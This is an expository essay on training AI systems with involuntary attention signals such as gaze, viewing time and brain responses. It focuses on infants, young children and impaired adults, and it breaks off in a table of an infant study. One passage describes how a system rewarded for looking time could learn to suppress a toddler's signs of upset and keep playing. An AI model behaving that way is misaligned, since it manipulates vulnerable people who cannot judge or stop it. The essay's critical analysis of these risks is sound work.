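# Training AI on involuntary attention signals from infants, young children and impaired adults

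## Attention signals, reward and endorsement

An attention signal is a measurable trace of where and how long someone attends, such as gaze direction, minutes spent on a video, a smile or a change in the brain's electrical activity. People produce many of these signals involuntarily. Cameras and other sensors can record them, and developers can train an AI system to elicit more of them. Most adults who dislike what such a system shows them can complain, change a setting or put the device away, but infants, young children and some adults with severe impairments can do so only partly or not at all.

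The running example is an invented product, a tablet companion that a company sells for children of about 18 months. The tablet plays short clips and talks in several voices. Its software uses the camera to estimate where the child is looking, learns which clips and voices keep the child looking, and uses those more often. Nobody has given the software information about what is good for the child, and the child is too young to provide it.

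The parts of this product already exist separately. *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) reported on the spread of AI from chatbots into toys, dolls and robots that companies build to befriend children, and CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* covered parents' worries about such toys in November 2026. Recording attention signals with a camera is also feasible. In *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping*, Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues (2023) showed 475 children aged 17 to 36 months short films on a tablet. The front camera filmed each child, and software extracted gaze, facial movement, head movement and blink rate from the video.

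That study took place in clinics, but gaze is harder to judge at home, where infants wriggle, lean out of the frame and sit in bad light. *Comparing automated gaze classifiers in infant looking studies* (Hagihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) tested three programs on webcam videos of 47 infants, the oldest about 13 months. The best program agreed with human coders on 85.4% of video frames when it only had to tell looking from looking away, and on 78.4% when it also had to tell left from right. Two human coders agreed with each other on 95.9% of frames in a sample of the same videos. A tablet running the best program would therefore misjudge whether an infant was looking in roughly one frame in seven. That is accurate enough for training, but the errors would matter when interpreting any single look.

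### Voluntary and involuntary attention

A person directs voluntary attention toward a goal of their own, as when they search a corridor for the exit sign. A stimulus can also draw attention involuntarily, regardless of what the person meant to look at. *Follow the sign! Top-down contingent attentional capture of masked arrow cues* gives the examples of a loud bang and a flash of light. Motion, strong contrast and faces can do the same. According to *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation*, the effects of involuntary attention peak at about 120 milliseconds and soon fade, while voluntary attention takes about 300 milliseconds to deploy and can last for many seconds.

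Anderson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Attention Habit II*, review experiments in which things once paired with a reward kept capturing attention after the rewards stopped, even though they were inconspicuous and people knew they were irrelevant to the task. Psychologists call this influence selection history. Anderson and colleagues argue that it also biases what people deliberately choose to look for, which makes involuntary and deliberate attention harder to separate. If toddlers learn in a similar way, a voice that has often come just before something pleasant will later draw the child's eyes for that reason alone, and the tablet's software controls which voices the child hears often.

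How well a clip holds attention also depends on what else is around, and a lit screen in a dim, quiet room has few competitors. *Terms of debate* (Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues, 2024), a glossary that 21 specialists with rival theories negotiated, treats capture as the outcome of a competition among the things in view, so that no stimulus has an intrinsic power to capture attention.

Involuntary attention is also difficult to identify in infants. In the laboratory, researchers recognise it by setting a task and observing attention go somewhere the task did not call for, but they cannot instruct an 18-month-old to ignore a dancing bear. They can observe only the infant's looking, which is one of what Kaldas (2022), in *Attention*, calls behavioural markers, the outward signs by which people recognise attention in others. Researchers therefore have to infer how much of that looking is involuntary.

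Attention signals fall on a range between the two kinds. Pupil size is close to the involuntary end because it changes with light, arousal and mental effort, and people have almost no direct control over it. Facial expressions are mostly spontaneous in toddlers, but older children and adults can also produce them deliberately. Gaze can shift along the range within a single look, as when a sudden noise draws a child's eyes and the child may then keep looking out of curiosity.

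Brain responses can fall at different points on the range. *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface* sorts brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into input for a computer, by what the user does. Passive interfaces read activity that the user did not voluntarily produce. Reactive ones detect the response to something the user is deliberately attending to, and active ones require a deliberate mental act, such as imagining moving a limb. Only passive interfaces are practical with toddlers, who cannot follow the instructions that the other two types require.

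Viewing time, or dwell time, is often only partly voluntary, even though a viewer can usually stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a viewer as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one forward-looking. The forward-looking side considers whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive side. Otherwise, the viewer goes straight on to the next item. An hour of viewing can therefore contain many decisions to stay or hardly any, and the total does not show which. Something similar may happen to the toddler on a shorter timescale. A single involuntary capture of attention fades in a fraction of a second, but a clip with a new cut or jingle every few seconds can trigger many in a row.

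Dwell time has another meaning in eye-controlled devices, where it is how long a user must look at a letter or button to select it. The user holds their gaze there on purpose.

### Reward and feedback

Reward is the number a learning system is trained to maximise. The system tries something, receives a reward and adjusts so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more frequent. For the tablet, the reward for a clip might be the number of seconds the camera detects the child looking at the screen.

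For many tasks, nobody can write down a suitable formula for the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot. In such cases, developers often have people judge samples of the system's behaviour and train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. They then use its predictions as the reward for training the system itself.

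The judgements can come from explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a choice between two answers or a tap on "show me less". Implicit feedback is what developers infer about a person's reaction from behaviour not meant as a judgement. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests the name "reactions" for implicit feedback on something the person has just observed. People who give implicit feedback are busy with their own task and, as *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) points out, may not know that a system is treating their behaviour as a judgement.

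Developers want implicit feedback because explicit feedback is scarce. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They recorded the mouse movements and webcam gaze of consenting adults reading chatbot answers, and used the recordings to predict which of two answers each reader preferred. Accuracy rose from 55% with the text alone to 64%. They could measure accuracy because the readers also said which answer they preferred. A toddler doesn't state a preference like this, so the makers of the tablet couldn't check in the same way what a long look means.

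The usual definition of implicit feedback also fits the toddler badly because it assumes a purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues describe such feedback as "a side-effect of actions directed at other purposes" and say it generally arises from a person's own efforts to get what they want. An adult who scrolls past an advertisement has a purpose, and the scrolling is some evidence of it, while a child whose head turns at a bang may have none. The wider definition, behaviour not meant as a judgement, covers both cases, but only in the adult's case is there a reason to infer from the behaviour what the person wants.

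### Revealed and endorsed preference

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who sits beside a bowl of potato chips and, almost without noticing, empties it. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

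The host relied on revealed preference, which is what a person's behavior suggests they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea in economics to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. An endorsed preference is a want that the person, on reflection, thinks they should act on. The guest who hopes to lose sight of the bowl has a revealed preference for chips and an endorsed preference for stopping. Asking people what they want helps to identify their endorsed preferences but does not guarantee it, because people misreport their wants and the wording of a question can sway their answers.

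Adults' actual and ideal preferences can differ measurably. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared a system that recommended the news article a person would actually most want to read with one that recommended the article they would ideally want to read. In the 2,504 cases where the recommendations differed, 52% of people chose to read the "actual" article and 40% the "ideal" one. Readers of the "actual" article enjoyed it more, but readers of the "ideal" article felt better off afterwards, averaging 3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale. People gave these ratings straight after reading one article, so the experiment is good evidence that the preferences differ but weak evidence about welfare over months.

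Writers differ on what reflection has to involve. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) defines "considered" preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) asks whether the person, looking back, would still support the course that events took or would prefer some readily available change to it. Both versions need somebody who can reflect, now or later. The 18-month-old has revealed preferences only in the thin sense that one clip holds the child's gaze longer than another, and has no endorsed preferences about clips. The child may later be able to look back and judge, but by then the tablet may have influenced that judgment.

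### Reward, information and stopping

Suppose the child turns away from the screen. The camera records the movement, and the software can use the same recording in three quite different ways.

If an AI is rewarded for a person's attention, training will favour whatever makes the person turn away less often, which might be a brighter clip or a sudden voice just as their head begins to move.

The tablet can instead treat the movement as information about the child's present state. It might slow the story down, or tell a parent that the child seems to have lost interest. Perochon and colleagues used their recordings as information. Their software learned to distinguish autistic from non-autistic children, and it was not rewarded when children looked longer. It identified 87.8% of the autistic children and correctly classified 80.8% of the neurotypical ones. *Enhancing learning experiences* presents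 a system that estimates learners' mental load from scalp electrodes and adjusts the pace to match. Such a system needs monitoring, because a developer could later tune the pace to lengthen sessions, which would turn the information into a reward.

A system can also treat turning away as a stop signal, meaning a sign of distress, overload or withdrawal that makes it pause and that it never tries to overcome. *Analyzing Passive BCI Signals to Control Adaptive Automation Devices* cites a driving experiment in which equipment read drivers' brain activity and interrupted a secondary task when it detected high mental workload. The tablet's equivalent would be to go quiet until the child or a parent came back to it.

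Research on reward learning tends to draw these lines differently. Kaufmann and colleagues list emergency stops as a kind of implicit feedback a system can learn from, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes treating even the decision to switch a robot off as evidence about reward, because the person chose the switch over correcting the robot or speaking to it. This is sensible when a competent adult is at the switch, but riskier with a toddler. A system that learns from every stop may learn to remove what upset the child, or to suppress the sign of upset and keep playing. A reward that counts seconds of looking favours whichever keeps the child's eyes on the screen, so a stop signal is safe only if pausing does not reduce the system's reward.

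### The people concerned

The people who cannot judge the result for themselves differ in what anyone could consult on their behalf.

| Group | Example | Endorsement that could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Infants who have never reflected | The 18-month-old with the tablet | None yet; perhaps a view in later life |
| Children who are beginning to reflect | A child who can say that a game is hard to stop playing | Partial, and changing with age |
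| Adults who have lost the ability | A person with advanced dementia | Earlier views, if someone knows them |
| Adults who never had it | A person with profound intellectual disability from birth | None, past or future |
| People who can reflect but cannot communicate | A person with complete paralysis and a clear mind | Present now, but out of reach |

The same person can fall into different categories at different times or on different subjects. A person with dementia may be able to judge a piece of music in the morning but not in the evening, and a child may have a settled view about bedtime stories and none about data. In most of these cases, a surrogate (a parent, guardian or carer who acts for someone who cannot) decides. The evidence available to surrogates varies. The daughter of a man with dementia can draw on what he used to say about television, while the parents of an 18-month-old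 have no earlier opinions to recall.

Some people can reflect but lack a way to communicate, and an attention signal can provide one. People with locked-in syndrome, for example, are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can still move their eyes. *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* cites a comparison among people with severe motor impairment in which eye-tracking systems were faster and more usable than an interface that read brain responses. When a person who communicates this way rests their gaze on "no" for the required time, they are giving explicit feedback. Treating that gaze as an involuntary reaction would discard the only judgement the person can express.

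A parent might welcome a tablet that ends the story when its camera detects tiredness in a child's face, but object to one that uses the same signal to learn how to keep the tired child watching. The question is whether an involuntary signal should ever serve as reward when the person giving it cannot judge whether the result is good for them.

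## How gaze, dwell time and brain signals become a reward

Developers have to turn a look into a number before it can serve as a reward. A sensor records the look, then software discards unusable recordings and reduces the rest to a few measurements. A model uses these measurements to estimate what the person preferred, and the developers train the AI system on the estimates. Chang and colleagues carried out all of these steps in their June 2026 study of adults reading chatbot answers, which makes it a useful example of the whole process.

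### From the camera to the measurements

Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose topics, asked AI chatbots at least three questions about each, and judged every answer before asking the next question. In 695 of the 1,336 cases, they saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which they preferred.

A program called WebGazer used each worker's own webcam to estimate where on the screen the worker was looking. Workers first had to calibrate it by following instructions, which included keeping their head inside a green box. About ten times a second, the website logged the estimated gaze position, the mouse position and the text character at each position.

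To clean the data, Chang and colleagues set a minimum tracking accuracy of 70%, checked how much of each answer a worker had viewed, and read the workers' summaries of their conversations. They kept 59 of the 83 workers. Because webcam gaze estimates jump around, they also counted a single gaze point inside an answer as a full second of looking at it. These checks rely on the reader sitting still and trying to do the task. It is normal for a toddler to keep looking away, but checks like these would probably throw out that child's data.

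The software then reduced each recording to measurements such as the time spent on each answer, the furthest character reached, and the average reading position in each of 20 time intervals. These average positions can show whether the reader went back over earlier text. Workers tended to prefer the answer they had spent longer on and read further into. The measurements also depended on the page layout. Gaze settled on the opening words of the right-hand answer but on the upper middle of the left-hand one, and workers read the left-hand answer faster. The mouse followed the eyes closely only in longer answers, where workers had to scroll.

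### Pairwise preferences and direct preference optimisation

Chang and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict each worker's stated choice from these measurements.

A standard reward model for chatbots uses only the text, and gives each answer a score. To learn scores from choices between pairs, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a person prefers A is:

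P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers train the reward model so that the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the person's choice. A probability of 88% gives a penalty of about 0.13, and a probability of 12% gives about 2.1.

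Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both would change nothing. The model can therefore learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good. Similarly, a tablet that learned from pairs of clips in this way could rank them by how well they held a child's gaze, but the top-ranked clip might still be a bad one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Developers keep a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training, and score each answer by how much more likely the model in training is to write it than the frozen copy is. They put these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the formula uses only the gap between the two scores, both answers can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further.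 Chang and colleagues often saw this happen, and they added a training term that keeps the preferred answer's probability up.

Researchers can also use gaze data directly in DPO. In *AlEYEgnment*, Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025) added a penalty for differences between a model's internal representation of a sentence and one derived from readers' eye movements. They reported better results at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, a much narrower task than learning what a reader wants.

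### Predicted gaze

GazeReward, the best-known system in this area, gives a reward model gaze measurements for each answer alongside the text. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Seeing Eye to AI* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. All of the gaze measurements are synthetic. Two existing models, which had learned from recordings of people reading other texts, predicted from the text how long a reader would spend on each word. One of them also predicted details such as the number of fixations (the pauses in which the eye rests on one spot).

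The synthetic gaze still improved the reward model. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues built the reward model from each of three language models and measured how often it scored the human-preferred answer higher. On OASST1, a collection of chatbot conversations ranked by volunteers, the best versions with gaze raised accuracy from about 66% to between 70% and 72%. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 53–55% to between 59% and 62%. The paper's headline gain of "over 10%" is relative to the starting accuracy, and the largest rise on these two datasets was about nine percentage points. The test sets were small, with 416 and 364 items. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the improved reward.

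A follow-up, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, because readers take in letters on both sides of the point they are looking at, and in English more on the right. This raised accuracy on OASST1 again, from 68–69% to about 75% in the better of two set-ups and by less than two points in the other. In the better set-up, the original method's accuracy had varied by four or five points from run to run, so some of the gain may come from steadier training. Lee and colleagues also used predicted gaze throughout.

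Predicted gaze depends only on the text, so it contains no information about how the person who judged an answer looked at it. The two experiments show that knowing how people generally read helps a model predict their judgements, but not that an individual's involuntary reactions reveal what that individual prefers. A company making children's products could use the same method by recording some toddlers, training a model to predict how long a new clip would hold a toddler's gaze, and using those predictions as a reward without putting a camera in any other home.

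### Recorded gaze and mouse movements

Chang and colleagues used real recordings to train language models. They first trained eight small models, most with one to four billion parameters, to imitate the chatbots' answers. They then applied DPO, using the random forest's predictions to decide which answer in each pair counted as preferred. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the models' answers to 300 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after DPO.

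| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting the worker's choice | Gain in answer quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse movements | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse movements | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The text-only figure is low partly because all of the chatbots were good and the workers did not know the topics well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs without any training for the task and reached only 53% accuracy. The 64% may be slightly too high because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using all of their data, including the pairs they later used to test the model. When they kept every measurement, accuracy was 61%.

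Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by about one and a half points but cut the gain from training by almost half. Chang and colleagues think the model overfitted the gaze data, learning random noise as if it were a real pattern, and that this made the trained models worse at longer answers. The results by answer length fit this explanation. Adding gaze barely changed the gain for short answers (from 0.22 to 0.20), but reduced it from 0.39 to 0.13 for medium answers and from 0.43 to 0.23 for long ones.

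The two measures can also diverge because they weight mistakes differently. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but the version of DPO that Chang and colleagues used gives more weight to pairs on which the reward model is confident. If noisy gaze data make the reward model confidently wrong about a few pairs, accuracy hardly changes, but training strongly reinforces the wrong preference on those pairs. Gaze may also have added very little, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point.

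The comparison in the last row of the table is uneven, so it doesn't show that mouse movements are a better guide than people's own judgements. The stated choices came without confidence levels, so Chang and colleagues had to use a plainer version of DPO for them. The random forest had also learned from those same stated choices, and without them it could not have told a long look of interest from one of confusion.

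This reward model needs a new recording for every answer it scores, unlike one that works from text. Each further round of training would require showing people the new answers and recording them again. A tablet in daily use would collect such recordings routinely.

### Brain responses

When people notice a mistake, their brains involuntarily produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can record by electroencephalography (EEG). *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. It trained a decoder to estimate the probability p that a response was a reaction to an error, and added 1 − p to the reward of a simulated robot arm. For most of the 12 people, the decoder was right 70–90%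 of the time.

The arm had to pick up a can and place it at a marked spot without hitting four obstacles. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts with the EEG-based reward. It succeeded in 54% with a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path, and never succeeded with a reward only for finishing the task, minus penalties for collisions. Kim and colleagues used stored EEG instead of a viewer's live reactions, so they showed that a signal of this quality can guide learning but did not test the system with a person reacting to the arm as it learned.

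The weight given to the brain signal makes a large difference. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) report a second experiment with the same recordings. They calculated the total reward as the task reward plus α(0.5 − p), where α is the weight of the brain signal. The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts without the signal, 37% with α at 0.3 and only 14% with α at 0.5. It also had fewer collisions at 0.5, and they suggest that amplified noise had made it too cautious. In the earlier experiment, the highest weight tested, 0.7, had worked best, so developers cannot assume that a weight that suits one task will suit another.

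Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood flow in the brain by shining infrared light through the forehead. The blood-flow response lags events by several seconds. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded 25 adults aged 19 to 27 as they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They used decoders to classify the play as good or bad from the blood flow. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.67, against 0.50 for guessing. With three grades of play instead of two, it was 0.46, against 0.33 for guessing.

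Those decoders had been trained on other data from the same people. For people not in the training data, the two-way scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, about the level of guessing. When Santaniello and colleagues tuned the decoders on a small sample of each new person's data, labelled with how well the machine had been playing, the scores rose to between 0.52 and 0.57. So even with healthy young adults, the decoders needed some labelled data from each person to do slightly better than guessing.

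In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot arm to pick up and place a cube. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference, but the arm learned faster when they added the signal to its Q-values, the running estimates of how well each action will eventually turn out. This improvement shrank as they added random errors to the decoder's output, which suggests that the brain signal caused it.

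### Viewing time in recommender systems

Recommender systems already use attention signals, usually viewing time, as reward on a very large scale. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how this works at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The report calls playing time the densest feedback signal available and notes that it tracks the time people spend in the app.

For each video, the system ranks the user's playing time against the same user's earlier playing times for videos of similar length, because simply adding up seconds would favor long videos. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, videos the user marked with "dislike" count as −1, and all others count as 0.

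Under this scheme, leaving a video after one second counts as 0. Only a deliberate tap on "dislike" can produce a negative value, and an 18-month-old cannot be expected to understand that button. Unless marked "dislike", videos in the top quarter of each batch count as successes, however poor the whole selection was.

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which reinforcement learning with a reward called P-Score increased watch time by 0.21% in Kuaishou's main app and by 0.71% in a lighter version of the app. The report takes these increases, together with more time in the app and more videos viewed, as a sign that users had a better experience. All three measures track how much people watched, so they can't show whether the experience improved.

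Newer recommenders that run on language models also use viewing time. *FlexRec* (2026) treats the share of a video that someone watched as a proxy for interest, and instructs the model to rank videos by how much of each the user is likely to watch. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), by Liu, Han and colleagues at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, points out that a video's length and popularity and the user's own habits all distort watch time. Their correction compares each watch time with those of similar users and videos, which removes some of the distortion but doesn't show whether the person was glad to have watched.

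The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* raised a problem that no such correction addresses. It argued that optimising for reactions such as pausing on a post would spread material that "people can't help rubbernecking", which comes close to describing involuntary attention. It found no sign that Twitter's published ranking code predicted how long people would pause on a post, and approved of the omission.

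Platforms can find out how inaccurate such signals are by asking users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta's existing rules for inferring interest were right for only 48.3% of the videos they identified as matches. Meta then trained a model to predict the survey answers from its existing behavioural predictions, and the figure rose to 63.2%. More than a third of the matches were still wrong, but Meta could measure the error because adults had answered the survey.

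### The calibration problem

Meta used adults' survey answers to teach a model what viewing time meant, and Chang and colleagues used workers' stated choices to do the same for gaze. The EEG and fNIRS decoders learned instead from known task outcomes, either when the robot had made an error or how far a player had strayed from near-optimal play. Comparing a signal with something already known is called calibration, and it can go slightly wrong even with adults. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that their labels recorded how well the robot had done, which may differ from what the person watching thought of it.

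An 18-month-old cannot judge whether half an hour of clips was good for them. The child may reach for one toy and push another away, but that is more behaviour to interpret and does not show whether the clips were good for the child. There is no task outcome to use either, because watching a clip has no correct result that a computer could check. The same problem arises for a robot tutor rewarded by children's smiles. A paralysed adult with a clear mind is in a better position because they can try to follow instructions while the equipment is set up.

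Developers might try to calibrate the system using data from other people. The EEG decoders trained on some adults did work on others, but all of those adults could recognise when the robot had gone wrong. Detecting an adult's surprise at a clumsy robot does not show whether a toddler's stare means delight, confusion or an inability to look away. Parents could label the recordings, but a model trained on those labels would predict the parents' opinions.

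Human coders can still check part of the tablet's pipeline by watching the video and judging whether the child was looking at the screen, as Hagihara and colleagues' coders did with infants. That tests the camera and the software, but not the assumption that more looking is better. The tablet's makers could reward seconds of looking, much as Kuaishou rewards playing time, but they would have no "dislike" that the child can use and no survey that could show how often the reward was wrong.

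## What an infant's looking measures

The tablet's makers could train its software to lengthen a child's looks without knowing why the child was looking. Developmental psychologists also have to infer why infants look, because infants cannot follow instructions or answer questions. Since about 1960, researchers have made these inferences by measuring where babies look and for how long. Hunter, Kızıldere and colleagues (2025) point out in *What have we learned about infant visual attention* that early researchers treated looking and attention as the same thing, although people can attend to something without moving their eyes to it. The meaning of a long look also changes with age, and in the first months it may mean only that the infant cannot yet look away.

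### Learning to look away

A newborn's gaze is mostly reflexive, drawn by high contrast, movement and large size. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, the brain areas for voluntary eye control begin to function only at about two to three months. Between about one and three months, infants have trouble taking their eyes off whatever is in front of them, which psychologists call sticky fixation or obligatory attention. *Attention control in preterm and term 5-month-old infants* cites an experiment in which infants looked at a central face while something else appeared to the side. Three-month-olds reliably looked over at the new object, but two-month-olds did not.

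The usual test of this ability is the gap-overlap task. A child looks at a picture in the middle of a screen, and a second picture appears to the left or right. In some trials the first picture vanishes a fifth of a second before the second appears, and in others it stays. The extra time the child takes to look at the second picture when the first stays measures how hard it is to look away from the first. *Development of attentional disengagement in typically developing children* (de Zwart, van Moorselaar and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 3,441 children in and around Utrecht, aged from 3 months to 15 years. Children kept getting faster at looking away throughout childhood, and individual children differed widely. The continued improvement is hard to reconcile with *Early Visual Attention in Preterm and Fullterm Infants*, according to which the ability reaches adult levels by five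 to six months.

Much of this research used still pictures, whereas a tablet plays video. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* notes that sticky fixation has largely disappeared by four months for still images but may last longer for moving ones. *An Integrated Perspective on Spatio-Temporal Attention and Infant Language Acquisition* reports that four-month-olds took longer to look away from a complex picture than a simple one. From six or seven months, infants also find it harder to look away from faces with strong emotional expressions, according to *Separating acoustic deviance from novelty during the first year of life*. An 18-month-old is well past the sticky period for still pictures, but we can't infer from that how easily the child can look away from a video full of expressive faces.

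Infants also get better at keeping their attention on something they have chosen. *Neural Markers of Attention at 6 Months* describes how spells of focused attention in free play lengthen over the first year, and how infants of six months or more are harder to distract while absorbed in an object. Over the same months, where infants look comes to depend less on contrast and movement and more on the meaning of the scene.

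Hunter and colleagues reject the older account that stimuli drive infants' looking at first and goals drive it later. They describe an experiment in which infants of 6 and 11 months saw a face among pictures of shoes, cups and bicycles. The infants were more likely to look at the most eye-catching object when the face was of another race than when it was of their own, so how strongly the object drew their attention depended on what else they could see and how they responded to it. In another experiment, 12-month-olds moved their heads to keep an object that interested them large in their field of view, which made the object they had chosen more conspicuous.

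### Habituation and "preference"

When an infant sees the same picture again and again, its looks become shorter, which psychologists call habituation. If a new picture then appears and the looks lengthen, the infant must have noticed a difference. This inference holds whether or not the infant likes the new picture, and researchers have used it to find out whether babies can tell apart colours, faces, speech sounds and numbers of objects.

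Researchers usually report such a result by saying that infants "prefer" the picture they looked at longer, but in this literature the word means only that they looked longer. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, review ten years of work by ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant experiments in many laboratories. They list surprise, interest, confusion and preference as possible meanings of a longer look, and say that their tasks can rarely distinguish between these. A product developer who read that infants prefer a certain kind of voice and concluded that infants enjoy it would be making a claim that the experiment had not tested.

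Infants also sometimes look longer at something they have already seen than at something new. The most influential explanation is a model that the psychologists Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames published in 1988. In their account, an infant who has seen an object only briefly prefers to keep looking at it until they have taken it in, and then looks longer at a new one. The switch comes sooner for older infants and simpler objects. Two babies of different ages could therefore look equally long at a clip they had both seen twice, the younger because it was still hard to follow and the older because there was nothing more interesting to look at.

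The model is difficult to refute with ordinary experiments because nobody directly measures how much of an object an infant has taken in. Researchers who find a preference for either the familiar or the new item can place their infants on the part of the model's curve that predicts it. *ManyBabies 5* sets out a plan to test the model on at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months, each of whom would go through 12 rounds. In the preferred version of the procedure, the infant first looks at a strange computer-generated figure or a fractal pattern for a set total time, and then sees it again beside a new one. Some figures have one appendage and others have four, to vary complexity. The team predicted that infants would favour the new item more strongly after longer familiarisation, at older ages and with simpler items.

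The *ManyBabies 5* team does not appear to have published any results yet. The team planned to finish collecting data in June 2024, but McMillan and colleagues still described the project as under way in June 2026, and Lancaster University's project page listed the end of August 2026 as the finishing date for Lancaster's part.

A more recent model of habituation explains looking by expected information. It treats each look as a run of brief, noisy glimpses. After each glimpse, the infant in effect compares how much it would learn from another one with how much it would gain by looking elsewhere. Looks shorten as a picture becomes familiar because less remains to learn from it. In a test of the model, 103 infants aged 7 to 10 months watched an animated animal up to nine times and then saw either the same animal or a new one. The more often they had seen an animal, the less they looked at it,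 and after eight or nine showings they looked clearly longer at the new one. They did not look longer at the familiar animal after any number of showings, although Hunter and Ames would have expected them to early on. This early preference for familiar things may still exist in other tasks, or may be too small for an experiment of this size to find.

The same model fitted infants' looking best when their perception was treated as noisier than adults'. If that is right, infants look for longer than adults partly because they get less information from each glimpse.

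On this account, a long look is a sign that the child still has more to gain from the screen than from the rest of the room. A bare room would therefore lengthen looks, as would a better story. The information on the screen also need not be useful. A clip that keeps changing before the child can take it in may always seem to have more to offer, and a reward based on looking time would credit it just as it would credit a clip the child is learning from.

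### An algorithm that chose faces for infants

The closest existing test of an optimiser aimed at infants' attention is a London laboratory study by Gui, Throm and colleagues (2024), *Neuroadaptive Bayesian optimisation to study individual differences in infants’ engagement*. An algorithm chose which photograph of a parent each baby, aged 6 to 9 months, would see next, in order to make one of the baby's brain responses as strong as possible. The study was designed to compare theories of social development.

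Before each session, an experimenter took 16 photographs of the parent, one for each combination of four expressions (very happy, smiling, neutral and angry) and four head positions, from facing the baby to turned fully sideways. For the angry expression, the experimenter asked the parent to look "grumpy". The baby then sat on the parent's lap, wearing a cap with eight electrodes.

The target was a wave called the Nc, a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the head between about a quarter and four-fifths of a second after a picture appears. Earlier studies had found a deeper dip when infants were paying attention, as judged by their heart rate. The baby saw one photograph 12 times, for half a second each time, and the software measured the average dip. The first four photographs were those at the corners of the grid (very happy or angry, facing the baby or turned fully away). The algorithm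 then estimated how strongly the baby would respond to every photograph, including those not yet shown, and how uncertain each estimate was. It used these estimates to choose the next photograph. The session ended when the algorithm had chosen the same photograph three times in a row, after 15 rounds, or if the baby showed distress.

Of 53 babies tested, 42 completed the experiment. The algorithm reached a stable choice for 41 of them, after nine rounds on average. Gui and colleagues allowed about 22 seconds for each round, so nine rounds would take a little over three minutes, not counting breaks.

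| Photograph of the parent | Babies for whom it was the final choice (of 42) | Average Nc when first shown, in microvolts (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, facing the baby | 18 | −6.5 |
| Angry, turned away | 9 | −8.1 |
| Very happy, facing the baby | 7 | −9.7 |
| Very happy, turned away | 8 | −9.3 |

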